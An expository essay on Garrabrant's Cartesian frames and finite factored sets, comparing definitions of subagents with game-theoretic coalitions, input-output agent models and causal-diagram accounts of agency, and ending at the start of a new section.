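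According to Garrabrant, the categorical definition is for elegance, the currying definition for understanding and the covering definition for ease of use. The elegance helps with some proofs, such as the proof that a subagent of a subagent is also a subagent. Suppose an assistant is a subagent of a sales department, which is a subagent of a corporation. Every morphism from the assistant's frame to ⊥ passes through the department's frame, and the remaining part, from the department's frame to ⊥, passes through the corporation's. So the assistant is a subagent of the corporation. To prove this with the currying definition, we would have to combine the game inside the department with the game inside the corporation.

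### Parts and commitments

*Cartesian Frames* gives a more precise version of the claim that "subagent" is a single concept. It calls a subagent *additive* if it results from a commitment, and *multiplicative* if it results from moving part of an agent's choice into the environment, as when we single out one member of a team. The paper proves that C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of D.

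Given a game Z, we delete any options of D's agent that never occur in Z, which amounts to a commitment. Every remaining option occurs in Z, so C's agent and the rest of the game divide those options.

For an example that needs both steps, we can add some detail to a case from Rohin Shah's summary, in which Alice decides whether to cook or eat out. Suppose she can cook pasta or curry, or go to a Thai or a Greek restaurant, and that nothing outside her affects the result. She now rules out curry. We then treat the decision between cooking and eating out as part of the environment, which leaves the part of her that chooses the details:

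| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| Thai if eating out | pasta | Thai |
| Greek if eating out | pasta | Greek |

This frame describes a subagent of the original Alice, but a commitment alone couldn't produce it, because her original frame has one column and this one has two different columns. Moving a choice into the environment wouldn't be enough either, because curry would still be possible.

The theorem also limits how complicated subagents can be. A corporation might make a commitment and hand a task to a department, which makes its own commitment and hands part of the task further down, through many levels. Since a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, we can always replace this chain with one commitment by the corporation and one division of what remains. Two arbitrary relations wouldn't usually combine so neatly, so this result is a better reason to treat the two relations together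 than the length of the definition is.

The combined relation does have a property that we wouldn't expect of parts and wholes. Garrabrant was surprised to find that two different agents can be subagents of each other. In his example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | cake | cake |
| pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

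Together, Alice and Bob choose cake or pie, so their frame has one column, and Alice is a subagent of the team. But if Alice commits to not letting Bob decide, her frame loses its last row, its two columns become identical, and it becomes equivalent to the team's frame. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice.

Each result makes sense on its own, since one treats Alice as a member of the team and the other treats the team as what she becomes after a commitment, but together they make it harder to read "subagent" as "part". Garrabrant had no simple description of when two agents are subagents of each other. He conjectured that for finite frames this amounts to adding and removing something like mixed strategies, where Bob acts as a coin whose result is hidden from the environment. He also gave an infinite example for which this fails.

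### The standard notion of a part

Category theory already has a general notion of a part, called a *subobject*, but Garrabrant didn't use it. A commenter on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, who was very experienced in category theory but not in Chu spaces, compared subobjects with subagents. A subobject of D comes from a kind of morphism into D called a monomorphism. The commenter explained that, for frames, a monomorphism's forward function never sends two agent options to the same one, and its backward function reaches every environment option. By the commenter's calculation, being a subobject is a strictly stronger condition than being a subagent.

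The standard notion of a subobject is too strong to capture the relation between a member and a team. In the button example, the team has one environment option, so a backward function can reach only one of Alice's two options. Alice is therefore not a subobject of her own team. The standard notion does capture the driver's commitment. The driver who gives up the country road is a subobject of the driver who keeps it, because a single morphism covers all three kinds of weather.

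Category theory provided the vocabulary for Garrabrant's definition of a subagent, but its ready-made notion of a part would have been the wrong one. He had to know what he wanted "subagent" to mean before he could choose a definition.

### Explaining it without notation

Shah tests whether a foundational theory will be useful in some application by checking whether its key results can be explained without "esoteric mathematical notation". Cartesian frames did very well overall. He skipped most of the proofs but could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems, though he notes that these aren't, and shouldn't be, as convincing as the proofs.

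Shah found the general definition of a subagent unintuitive enough to leave out of his summary, and he instead explains the two special cases separately. In one, a supervisor controls a whole team of subagents. In the other, the supervisor chooses which subagent takes control. His summary leaves out Garrabrant's claim that the two cases belong together.

Shah doesn't say which definition he had in mind, and the categorical one would be the hardest to explain. The currying definition needs much less notation, and Garrabrant paraphrases it as C's agent playing a game in which the stakes are to help decide what D's agent does. The result about additive and multiplicative subagents also lets us describe a subagent plainly, as what remains of an agent after it gives up some options and hands over part of the choice among the rest. So the idea may well pass Shah's test even though its shortest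 definition fails.

The test measures how well we can explain a theory, not how easily someone could have found it or proved its results. Shah could leave out the categories because Garrabrant had already done the proofs. Still, his success is evidence that readers can understand the theory's claims about agents without category theory.

### What the agreement is evidence for

Garrabrant told Filan that he took the short definition's simplicity, and its agreement with the intuitive one, as signs that he had found a natural concept. Simplicity alone is weak evidence, because other relations are also simple in the language of categories. "There is a morphism from C to D" is even shorter, and "C is a subobject of D" is about as short for anyone who knows the term. The three relations differ on the handshake and on Alice's place on her team, and we can tell which one deserves the name "subagent"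 only by looking at such examples.

Agreement between definitions can be strong evidence that they capture the right concept when they have different origins. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church defined computable functions by rules for rewriting expressions, and Alan Turing defined them by an imaginary machine. Both definitions picked out the same functions, which helped persuade mathematicians that they had captured what it means to compute something. Garrabrant's three definitions of a subagent also agree, but they are less independent. All three start from Cartesian frames, and the covering definition is little more than the categorical one with "morphism to ⊥" replaced by "column". The currying definition adds more, because it starts from the idea of a game inside a team.

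Garrabrant set out to capture team members and commitments with the definition, so its success in those cases should count for less. Cases he didn't design it for, such as Alice and Bob's choice of dessert, are more informative. The definition gives an unexpected but defensible result there.

A worse case, which Garrabrant doesn't discuss, is that the definition can make someone a subagent of a team he isn't on. Suppose that Charlie can also press the button, and that the worlds record only whether somebody pressed it. The team of Alice and Bob can either guarantee P or leave the result to Charlie, and Charlie can either guarantee P or leave the result to them. After we delete duplicates, the two frames are identical, so Charlie is a subagent of the team. If the worlds also record who pressed the button, he is no longer a subagent, because a morphism from his frame to the team's would have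 to equate a world in which he presses with one in which he doesn't.

The coarse description causes this mistake about Charlie, just as it caused the tensor's spurious environment, so the mistake isn't a reason to prefer a different definition. But it does limit what we can learn from the agreement between the three definitions. They are provably equivalent, so they all make the same mistake, and comparing them could never have revealed it.

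## Alternatives without categories: input–output agents, games and causal diagrams

The earlier models of agents that most influenced Garrabrant were Hutter's agent model, game theory and Pearl's causal diagrams, none of which needs category theory. He thought frames would handle overlapping agents better, so we can start by trying each earlier model on a small example with two overlapping agents.

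### Two teams with one member in common

Alice can press a red button or leave it alone. Carol has the same choice about a blue button in the next room, and Bob has to press one of the two. Alice and Bob are the red team, and Bob and Carol are the blue team. The worlds record all three choices in order, so 1r0 is the world in which Alice presses, Bob presses red and Carol doesn't press. The red team's frame is:

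| | Carol presses | Carol doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses, Bob picks red | 1r1 | 1r0 |
| Alice presses, Bob picks blue | 1b1 | 1b0 |
| Alice doesn't, Bob picks red | 0r1 | 0r0 |
| Alice doesn't, Bob picks blue | 0b1 | 0b0 |

The blue team's frame contains the same eight worlds in a different arrangement:

| | Alice presses | Alice doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bob picks red, Carol presses | 1r1 | 0r1 |
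| Bob picks red, Carol doesn't | 1r0 | 0r0 |
| Bob picks blue, Carol presses | 1b1 | 0b1 |
| Bob picks blue, Carol doesn't | 1b0 | 0b0 |

Bob's own frame has two rows and four columns, and he is a subagent of both teams, but neither team is a subagent of the other. In a morphism from the red team's frame to the blue team's, one side of the condition would contain Alice's choice as a member of the red team, and the other her choice as part of the blue team's environment. The condition has to hold for every combination, including those where the two choices differ, so there is no such morphism.

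The two teams can't combine into a larger one either. The red team can ensure that Bob picks red and the blue team can prevent it, so by Garrabrant's result in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, their tensor has no columns.

Frames therefore describe the overlap well, but we wrote both matrices already knowing who makes which choice, so we should give the other models the same information.

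### Policies that map histories to actions

In the input–output model, an agent emits an action at each step, and an environment returns an observation and a reward. A *policy* maps the history of actions, observations and rewards to the next action. The environment specifies the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

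A *partially observable Markov decision process* is a version of this model with a hidden state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with known probabilities, and the agent's observations give only partial information about the state. AIXI doesn't need the probabilities in advance. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits reduce that weight by a factor of about a thousand.

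The model works best when an agent has to learn. Suppose Bob spends the whole day at one of the buttons, and Alice initially thinks red and blue are equally likely. Every minute, a light shows her which button he is at, with 80% accuracy. Each minute in which somebody presses red adds 3 to Alice's total, but pressing it herself subtracts 1, and she learns her total only at the end of the day.

If Alice presses, she gets 2 for that minute. If she doesn't, she gets on average 3 times the probability that Bob is at the red button, so not pressing is better when that probability is more than 2/3. One red light raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, two raise it to about 0.94, and a red light and a blue light cancel out. Her best policy is therefore to leave the button alone whenever the light has shown red more often than blue.

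A frame has no probabilities or rewards, so we can't use it to find the best policy. Its rows can list the policies, but the matrix grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If an agent sees one of two observations and then takes one of two actions in each round, two rounds give 64 policies and 8 environments, and three rounds give 16,384 policies and 128 environments. These figures include only deterministic policies and environments, with duplicates counted once.

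The input–output model is limited because it has only one boundary. To treat the red team as the agent, we let each action be a pair of choices by Alice and Bob, and let the agent observe what Carol does. To treat the blue team as the agent, we need a second model with different actions. Both models work, but they don't specify that Bob's half of an action is the same choice in each. We could connect them by mapping the histories of both models to a common set of worlds. But then each model has a set of policies, a set of environments and a function from policy–environment pairs to worlds, which together form a frame.

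Maps between input–output agents are easy to define. An adapter can translate each of one agent's actions into an action for another agent, and translate the second agent's observations back for the first. These adapters compose, and they resemble morphisms between frames. However, an adapter needs memory to connect an agent that acts once a day with one that acts every hour, and we would then have to decide when two adapters with different memories count as the same map. We would also have to compare probabilities of outcomes instead of single worlds. Even then, an adapter would only let one agent act in another's environment, not move Bob across an agent–environment boundary.

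### Players and coalitions

A normal-form game can have more than two players, each with their own strategies and payoffs. If we record outcomes instead of payoffs, we get a *game form*. A Cartesian frame is a two-player game form, so game theorists already had the same object without using categories.

Adding payoffs lets us predict what the players will do. Suppose Alice's payoffs are the same as before, Carol has the same payoffs for the blue button, and Bob gets 2 for pressing red and 1 for pressing blue. Bob will press red whatever the others do. Alice then does better by leaving the red button alone (3 instead of 2), and Carol does better by pressing blue (2 instead of 0), so the predicted world is 0r1. We couldn't predict this from the frames, which only describe which sets of worlds each person or team can ensure.

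Some information in a game's tree (its extensive form) can't be recovered from its matrix. If Alice and Bob choose one after the other without learning each other's choice, the matrix is the same whoever goes first. Garrabrant's project of recovering the tree is therefore more useful when we don't already have one.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* claims that game theory can't represent nontrivial agents that intersect other agents. Coalitions seem to be a counterexample. A coalition is any subset of the players, so {Alice, Bob} and {Bob, Carol} are overlapping coalitions. If we treat each coalition's joint strategies as rows and everyone else's as columns, we get the two matrices above.

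We can also ask what each coalition can force. Alice and Bob can keep anyone from pressing red, which neither can do alone, and Bob and Carol can do the same for blue. The two coalitions can't both succeed, because Bob has to press something. Coalitions with no common member never conflict like this, because each can carry out its plan whatever the other does. A conflict therefore shows that two coalitions share a member. Garrabrant's proof about the tensor uses the same reasoning.

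A *coalitional game* assigns each coalition the total payoff it can guarantee for its members. Let us change the payoffs so that Alice gets 1 if nobody presses red, Carol gets 1 if nobody presses blue, and everyone can share their winnings. Alice and Bob can guarantee 1 if she doesn't press red and he presses blue. Bob and Carol can do the same with the colours reversed. Alice and Carol can also guarantee 1 by pressing nothing, since Bob can press only one button. Nobody can guarantee anything alone, and all three together can't get more than 1.

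No division of this prize is stable, because some pair can always do better by leaving out the third player. Each pair could get 1 on its own, so in a stable division each pair's shares would have to add up to at least 1. The three shares would then add up to at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. Coalitional games describe this kind of competition between overlapping teams well, while frames don't describe it at all.

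One objection is that a coalition isn't necessarily an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that models of coalitions can show which groups might form and what they might achieve, but not whether a group is a unified agent. The objection is true, but it applies equally to frames, which treat any set of options as belonging to an agent.

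*Cartesian Frames* also contrasts its approach to groups with social choice theory, which is about combining individual preferences into a group preference. In social choice theory, the group and its members rank the same alternatives, whereas a team in a frame can have options that no member has. But coalitions in game theory can also have such options, so this contrast isn't an advantage of frames over game theory as a whole.

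### When the list of players is too short

A better defence of Garrabrant's claim is that coalitions presuppose a fixed list of players. Two coalitions can overlap only in whole players on the list. If Bob makes two decisions and only one belongs to the red team, we have to replace him with two players. This is easy if we know in advance how finely we will need to divide people, but a finer division doesn't always help.

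Suppose one agent chooses between always and never carrying an umbrella, and another chooses between carrying it exactly when it rains and carrying it exactly when it is sunny. Their options are:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: always | ur | us |
| First agent: never | nr | ns |
| Second agent: when it rains | ur | ns |
| Second agent: when it is sunny | nr | us |

The agents overlap because they control the same umbrella, but they have no options in common. If every combination of strategies must lead to a different world, four worlds allow only two players, the weather and one other, each with two strategies. The game can therefore include either agent as a player, but not both.

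A game theorist could instead include a player who can see the sky and has all four strategies. Each of our agents is then that player restricted to two of those strategies. Game theory can therefore represent this overlap as a restriction on strategies rather than as a coalition. In Garrabrant's theory, both a member of a coalition and a player with restricted strategies are subagents.

Garrabrant makes this point more generally in *Boundaries vs Frames*. He uses "boundary" for a division of the world's objects into an inside and an outside, and "frame" for a division of its possible states into two independent parts. Every boundary can be rewritten as a frame, but some frames don't correspond to any boundary. For example, no boundary could put one of the two umbrella agents inside and the other outside.

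His claim about game theory is therefore too strong. Game theory can represent overlapping agents if the list of players is detailed enough, but it has no single relation that covers both kinds of overlap and no standard way to compare agents from different player lists.

Morphisms between games could provide such a comparison, and they already exist. Vannucci's *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024) defines categories of coalitional, strategic and extensive game forms and shows that they are isomorphic to full subcategories of the category of two-valued Chu spaces, meaning that each subcategory contains some of the Chu spaces and all the morphisms between them. Vannucci's earlier attempt, in 2007, used categories with only identity morphisms for everything but coalitional games. Games with payoffs or preferences need Chu spaces with additional structure to represent the players' rankings.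 So in this case, adding morphisms to game theory meant adopting category theory, and even the same kind of category that Garrabrant used.

### Causal diagrams and the test for an agent

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes and random noise. A diagram of the model has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, we replace its function, for example with a fixed value, and leave the others unchanged.

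An *influence diagram* divides the variables into decisions, utilities and chance variables. A diagram with several agents is also called a *causal game*. The agent chooses a rule for making each decision, which has no function of its own. The arrows into the decision show what information the rule can use.

In our example, the three people's choices are decisions, and each button has a variable for whether it goes down. Arrows run from Alice and Bob to the red button and from Bob and Carol to the blue one. We can see immediately that Alice has no influence on the blue button, whereas in a matrix we would have to compare cells.

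The great advantage of causal models is that we can test them by experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They give the example of a mouse on the middle square of three, which can go left or right. The ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

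0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these chances swap. A mouse that learns this and changes direction is an agent.

Experiments can also show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. To represent these experiments, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes.

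Their definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat wouldn't adapt either if its heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Frames have no such test, since we can put the rock's possible sizes in the rows and call the rock an agent.

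The result of the test depends on how we build the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their method finds an agent only in the version that has them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence on the choice of ordinary variables. For example, if we leave out a utility but include its causes, the method labels the causes as utilities. They offer advice on choosing variables, but the modeller still has to choose them.

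*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle. It starts from the idea that treating a system as an agent is optional and can generally be done in many ways. This is close to Garrabrant's view that a frame is one way of looking at the world. If the paper's idea is correct, the lack of a test for agency is less of a problem for frames.

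### Bob in a causal diagram

Kenton and colleagues advise against using variables where a value of one rules out a value of the other. Using one variable for the red team's joint choice and another for the blue team's would break that rule, because if Bob picks red as a member of the red team, he can't pick blue as a member of the blue team.

The method of Kenton and colleagues assigns every decision to exactly one agent, so we can't keep a separate decision for each person and assign Bob's to both teams. The method links each decision to the utilities it is adapted to, and treats everything connected by these links as one agent. If Alice cares about the red button, Carol about the blue one and Bob about both, the links run from Alice through Bob to Carol, so the method would treat all three as one agent. Kenton and colleagues report the same problem with a human and a robot that share a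 goal, and hope to fix it in future work.

Jørgensen and colleagues get around this by relating a detailed causal model to a coarser one. Each coarse variable represents one or more detailed variables, and no two coarse variables share a detailed one. The coarse model is an *abstraction* of the detailed one if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the results must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

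The two teams still can't appear in the same coarse model, because both would have to represent Bob's decision. But we can build one coarse model with the red team and Carol, and another with Alice and the blue team, and check each against the detailed model. This is much like having two frames over the same set of worlds, except that we have to start with a separate variable for Bob.

In return, the theory can tell us whether it makes sense to treat a team as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared their errors with those from assuming that nothing had changed:

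| How each country decides | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, where voters pay for the costs they impose on others | 95% lower |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 89% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% higher |

So thinking of a country as an agent was useful under the first two systems but not under the third. The simulation was only a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues say they put simplicity ahead of realism. Still, it measures something that frames leave out, since a frame whose rows are a country's possible pollution levels would be the same under all three systems.

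Abstractions are the obvious candidates for morphisms between causal models. They compose, since an abstraction of an abstraction still predicts the effects of interventions correctly. Weichwald and Eigil Rischel had already published a paper on a category of causal models in 2021. But an abstraction relates two descriptions of the same system, whereas a morphism between frames can also relate agents with different options, such as the driver before and after she discovers the country road.

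To compare causal models in that way, we would need maps that translate decisions forward and the environment's behaviour backward, and also translate interventions. Such maps would be harder to check than morphisms between frames, and we would still have to choose the variables first. Jørgensen and colleagues hope to translate their theory into a framework that handles abstraction more naturally, such as the one Garrabrant and others published in 2024, which builds on Garrabrant's later work with factored sets.

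## Factored sets and the return to plain set theory

After finishing the posts on frames in late 2020, Garrabrant asked himself what they were missing. He told Filan that two parts of the definition bothered him because he had assumed them rather than derived them.

Garrabrant preferred to see the function from A × E to W as a relation between pairs in A × E and worlds in W that meets a condition, namely that each pair goes with exactly one world. In the 2×2 umbrella frame, the product A × E is a set of four pairs, but the frame also specifies how to change the person's choice and leave the weather alone, or the reverse. If the pairs' labels were scrambled, we couldn't tell which pairs differed only in the weather. Garrabrant wanted to express this extra information as a condition too, and the attempt led him to factored sets.

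### Factoring a set

He presented the new theory in a 2021 talk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the transcript. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* begins with partitions. A partition divides a set S into non-empty parts that don't overlap. We can think of it as a question about an element of S, with one part for each possible answer.

A *factorization* of S is a set of such questions, which Garrabrant calls *factors*. Every factor must have more than one possible answer, and every combination of answers, one per factor, must fit exactly one element of S. A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

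Garrabrant lists the factorizations of {0, 1, 2, 3}, but the four umbrella worlds will do as well. Three questions divide them into two pairs:

- *carrying* asks whether the person has an umbrella, and separates {ur, us} from {nr, ns};
- *weather* asks whether it rains, and separates {ur, nr} from {us, ns};
- *suited* asks whether the person is properly equipped, with an umbrella in rain or without one in sun, and separates {ur, ns} from {us, nr}.

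Any two of these questions make a factorization. The fourth factorization has a single factor, which simply asks which world it is.

| Factors | Answers that pick out ns |
|---|---|
| which world? | ns |
| carrying, weather | no umbrella, sun |
| carrying, suited | no umbrella, suited |
| weather, suited | sun, suited |

There are no others, because the numbers of answers must multiply to four and all the parts of a factor must be the same size.

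### Time without arrows

The *history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. Garrabrant uses history to define both time and independence. A partition X is *before* a partition Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history, and *strictly before* Y if Y's history also contains other factors. X and Y are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors.

If the factors are carrying and weather, each has only itself in its history, so the two are orthogonal. We need both to work out whether the person is suited, so both come strictly before suited. If the factors are carrying and suited, weather comes last instead. The order of events therefore depends on the factorization as well as on the set of worlds.

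To turn a frame into a factored set, let S be the set of pairs in A × E. The 4×2 umbrella frame gives eight pairs, and the factors are the person's policy and the weather. The function to W becomes a partition that groups pairs leading to the same world. For example, ur is the part that contains "always carry, rain" and "carry exactly when it rains, rain". Whether the person carries an umbrella depends on both factors, so the weather is strictly before carrying. In the 2×2 frame, carrying depends only on the person's choice and is orthogonal to the weather. We can therefore tell, without separately defining observation, that only the first person can look at the sky before deciding.

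Orthogonality given some fact is harder to define. Suppose we learn that the person is suited, which leaves only ur and ns. We can no longer vary carrying and weather separately, because changing only one would give a world that we have ruled out. Garrabrant told Filan that we can handle this by merging as few factors as possible until the remaining worlds are again every combination of some of each factor's answers. Here we have to merge carrying and weather into one factor. Both questions then depend on that factor, so they aren't orthogonal given that the person is suited.

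The main theorem of *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant's paper on the theory, connects this definition with probability. X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

for all their possible answers x, y and z, and for every probability distribution P that makes the factors independent. This equation is the usual test for X and Y being independent given Z.

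The proof uses only sets and algebra, and treats each probability as a polynomial. Let u, n, r and s be the probabilities of umbrella, no umbrella, rain and sun. The probability of ur is u·r, and the probability of being suited is u·r + n·s. For carrying and weather to be independent given that the person is suited, (u·r)² would have to equal u·r × (u·r + n·s) whatever the four probabilities are, and it doesn't.

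The theorem lets us infer an order of events from data. Suppose records over many days show that carrying and weather are independent, and we take this as a sign that they are orthogonal. We can work out carrying from weather and suited together, so every factor in carrying's history belongs to the history of weather or suited. None of them belongs to weather's history, so they all belong to suited's. The same reasoning applies to weather, so carrying and weather both come before suited, whatever the factors are.

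Garrabrant used a similar example to suggest that the theory can be used to distinguish good concepts from bad ones. In the example, an object has the number zero or one and is either green or blue. We could also describe it by its number and whether it is "grue", meaning green with a zero or blue with a one. If number and colour are independent, they are more basic than grue under the theory.

Coincidences can spoil such inferences. If it rains on exactly half of all days, carrying and suited are independent as well, and the same reasoning would put suited before weather. Garrabrant acknowledged that his method, like Pearl's, can't handle a probability of exactly one half, which someone with no information might well assign. He suggested adding symmetries to the theory, but hadn't worked out how that would affect the theorem.

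### Why it isn't category theory

Filan complained to Garrabrant that much of this work seemed like it could be category theory. He said that a partition is basically a function with the names of its values removed, and that category theory has pictures. He also found sets of sets of sets of sets confusing after a while. Garrabrant agreed that it could be category theory and said he knew most of the categorical version and had worked out a lot of it, but he had presented the theory as combinatorics, the subject of his doctorate.

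He gave three reasons. He trusted his taste less in category theory, he kept changing things when he worked in it instead of finishing the theory, and he thought categories would add "artificial prerequisites". Someone who knows what a set is can follow nearly all the proofs, so any further prerequisite would add comparatively a lot to what readers need to learn.

Garrabrant's remaining reason was that the number of factorizations of a set, counted for sets of each size, gives a sequence that was surprisingly missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which mathematicians use to find out whether others have come across the same numbers. A set with six elements, for example, has 61 factorizations. There are 720 ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with the six elements, but reordering the rows or columns makes no difference, which leaves 720/12 = 60, and the single-factor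 case makes 61. A set with eight elements has 1,681 factorizations, and a set with a prime number of elements has 1. The encyclopedia had over 300,000 sequences, with the count of partitions at number 110. Garrabrant, who doesn't consider himself scholarly, took the sequence's absence as an objective sign that the idea was new, and thought it would help him to interest other people.

The sequence is missing from the encyclopedia only if we count factorizations as set theory does, treating those that differ only in how the elements are labeled as distinct. Category theorists usually treat isomorphic objects as the same, and three of the four factorizations of a four-element set differ only in their labels. Counted up to isomorphism, there are two factorizations for four elements, two for six and three for eight. These are the numbers of ways to write 4, 6 and 8 as products of numbers greater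 than one, and that sequence is in the encyclopedia. The combinatorial presentation made the idea look new, though it might have looked familiar in categorical terms. But a missing sequence is weak evidence that an idea is useful, and Garrabrant didn't claim it was more than a good opening.

The other two reasons concern the author and his readers, so they leave open whether a categorical version would be better mathematics. Garrabrant expected such a version to be "pretty nice", and converting everything to category theory was the first project he suggested for other people. One reader of his posts began the conversion by defining two partitions as orthogonal if a pushout, a standard construction that here extracts what their histories have in common, is empty. The reader posted this part without waiting for the conditional version, which was taking a while. Nobody seems to have published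 a complete categorical treatment since.

Later work has used measure theory, the mathematics behind modern probability, to extend the theory to infinite sets. Garrabrant had kept to finite sets because histories can fail to exist in infinite ones. Suppose we have an endless sequence of coin tosses, with one factor for each toss, and want to know whether it contains only finitely many heads. We can ignore the first ten tosses, or the first million, and still answer from the rest, so there is no smallest set of tosses that settles the question. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the theory in terms of random elements, which are like random variables except that their values needn't be numbers, and obtains the finite results as a special case. It also shows how to express Pearl's diagrams in these terms, which makes his graphical test for independence an instance of the more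 general notion.

### A subagent without morphisms

Garrabrant had defined C as a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D. He told Filan that this translates into factored sets as "D screens off C from the world". C, D and the world W are now partitions of the same set S. C represents the subagent's choices, D represents the larger agent's choices, and W represents whatever we care about. D screens off C from W if C and W are orthogonal given D, which means that once we know D, learning more about C tells us nothing more about W.

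Garrabrant imagines a team that talks on an internal platform and acts only through official channels. If a member has no other influence on the world, someone who has seen the team's official output learns nothing more about the world from the member's private messages.

We can check this on the button that Alice, Bob and Charlie can each press. Let S have one factor for each person's choice, and let W record only whether the button is pressed. Let D record whether at least one of Alice and Bob pressed it.

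- If one of them did, the button is pressed, and knowing Alice's own choice adds nothing.
- If neither did, we already know Alice's choice, and the result depends on Charlie.

D therefore screens off Alice, and she is a subagent of the team. It doesn't screen off Charlie, because when Alice and Bob both hold back, his choice determines the result. The definition for frames made Charlie a subagent of this team when the worlds were equally coarse. The factored set avoids this mistake because it represents the three people's choices separately in S, even when W doesn't.

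The translation also has drawbacks. Orthogonality is symmetric, so if D screens off Alice from the world, it also screens off the world from Alice. We can then swap the two and call the world a subagent of the team, with Alice as the thing we care about. The original relation was not symmetric, and Garrabrant suspected that the translation might have lost something. Filan found the swap strange and asked whether restricting which partitions count as agents would prevent it. Garrabrant had no good reason to want a restriction, since part of his aim was to avoid deciding what counts as an agent.

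Commitments seem to be one of the losses. When the driver promises not to take the country road, she has two options instead of three. But each partition in the new definition divides the whole of S, including the cases in which she takes that road. So the driver after her promise is not a partition of the same set as the driver before it, and the definition gives no direct way to compare them.

Another loss, which Garrabrant doesn't mention in the interview, is that a subagent of a subagent need not be a subagent. Take the umbrella worlds, with carrying and weather as the factors, and suppose we care only about the weather. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so even an agent with a single option screens off carrying from it. There is nothing to learn about an agent with a single option, so any partition, including suited, screens off that agent. If a subagent of a subagent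 were always a subagent, suited would therefore screen off carrying from the weather. But once we know that the person is suited, we can infer from an umbrella that it is raining.

The example is artificial, since nobody would call "suited" an agent, and a restriction of the kind Filan had in mind might exclude it. But frames require no such restriction, because composing the maps guarantees that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

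The case gives some support to both sides. The idea of a subagent survived without categories, and a story about a team's messages can explain it to a newcomer. But Garrabrant translated the short categorical definition, with ⊥ read as the world, because he saw factoring through D as similar to screening off. A reader could have reached screening off from the story alone, though in Garrabrant's account it came from the morphisms. The version without morphisms also loses a property that they had guaranteed.

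Factored sets also didn't settle what an agent is. Garrabrant had informally described agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past because an agent predicts it and acts on the prediction. After building a theory in which time doesn't run backwards, he told Filan that he felt more confused than before about how to define agents.

### Frames for philosophers and for a computer

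The theory of frames also has a version that uses less category theory. When Garrabrant (2021) announced the papers on both theories, he explained that Herrmann and Lopez-Wild had rewritten the one on frames for philosophers. The paper on factored sets was almost identical to his posts. This difference fits what he had said about prerequisites, although he may not have been looking for philosophical readers with that paper.

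The philosophers' version, *Cartesian Frames*, keeps morphisms in the main text but moves most of the category theory to an appendix, mostly the proof that frames form a category and the constructions that treat them as one. It defines morphisms immediately after frames, and its first definition of a subagent is the categorical one. It uses that definition for the result about subagents of subagents. For its main theorem, about commitments and divided choices, it uses the other definitions and works with sets and functions. The authors evidently thought maps between frames were more worth explaining to readers who know decision matrices than the category as a whole.

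When Ramana Kumar translated the theory into higher-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, his formalisation required the objects of a category to form a set. Chu(W) has too many objects for that. If all the frames over W formed a set, we could take any collection of them and build a new frame that has those frames as its agent options. Different collections would give different frames, so there would be at least as many frames as collections of frames. This contradicts Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than elements.

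Mathematicians have standard ways around this problem, such as distinguishing sets from larger collections called classes, but Kumar couldn't find a neat way to do this in higher-order logic. He asked Garrabrant whether allowing only finite frames would lose much. Garrabrant didn't think so, because he had mostly imagined finite cases, though he could see a use for infinite frames if someone added strategies that involve chance. Kumar later published his formalisation of frames and began formalising factored sets.

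The difficulty doesn't affect the theory's results about any particular agent. We need one frame to find out what an agent can ensure, and two frames and ⊥ to check whether it is a subagent of another. The total number of frames matters only if we treat Chu(W) as a single object. However, Kumar's restriction also requires W to be finite, because the agent of ⊥ has one option for every world.

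## Other categories in which agents have been modelled

Mathematicians have described players, programs and interacting systems in several categories whose maps, like those of Chu(W), have a forward and a backward part. These categories differ in how closely outcomes must match and in what the backward part may depend on, so the choice of category determines which agents we can compare.

### Letting outcomes improve

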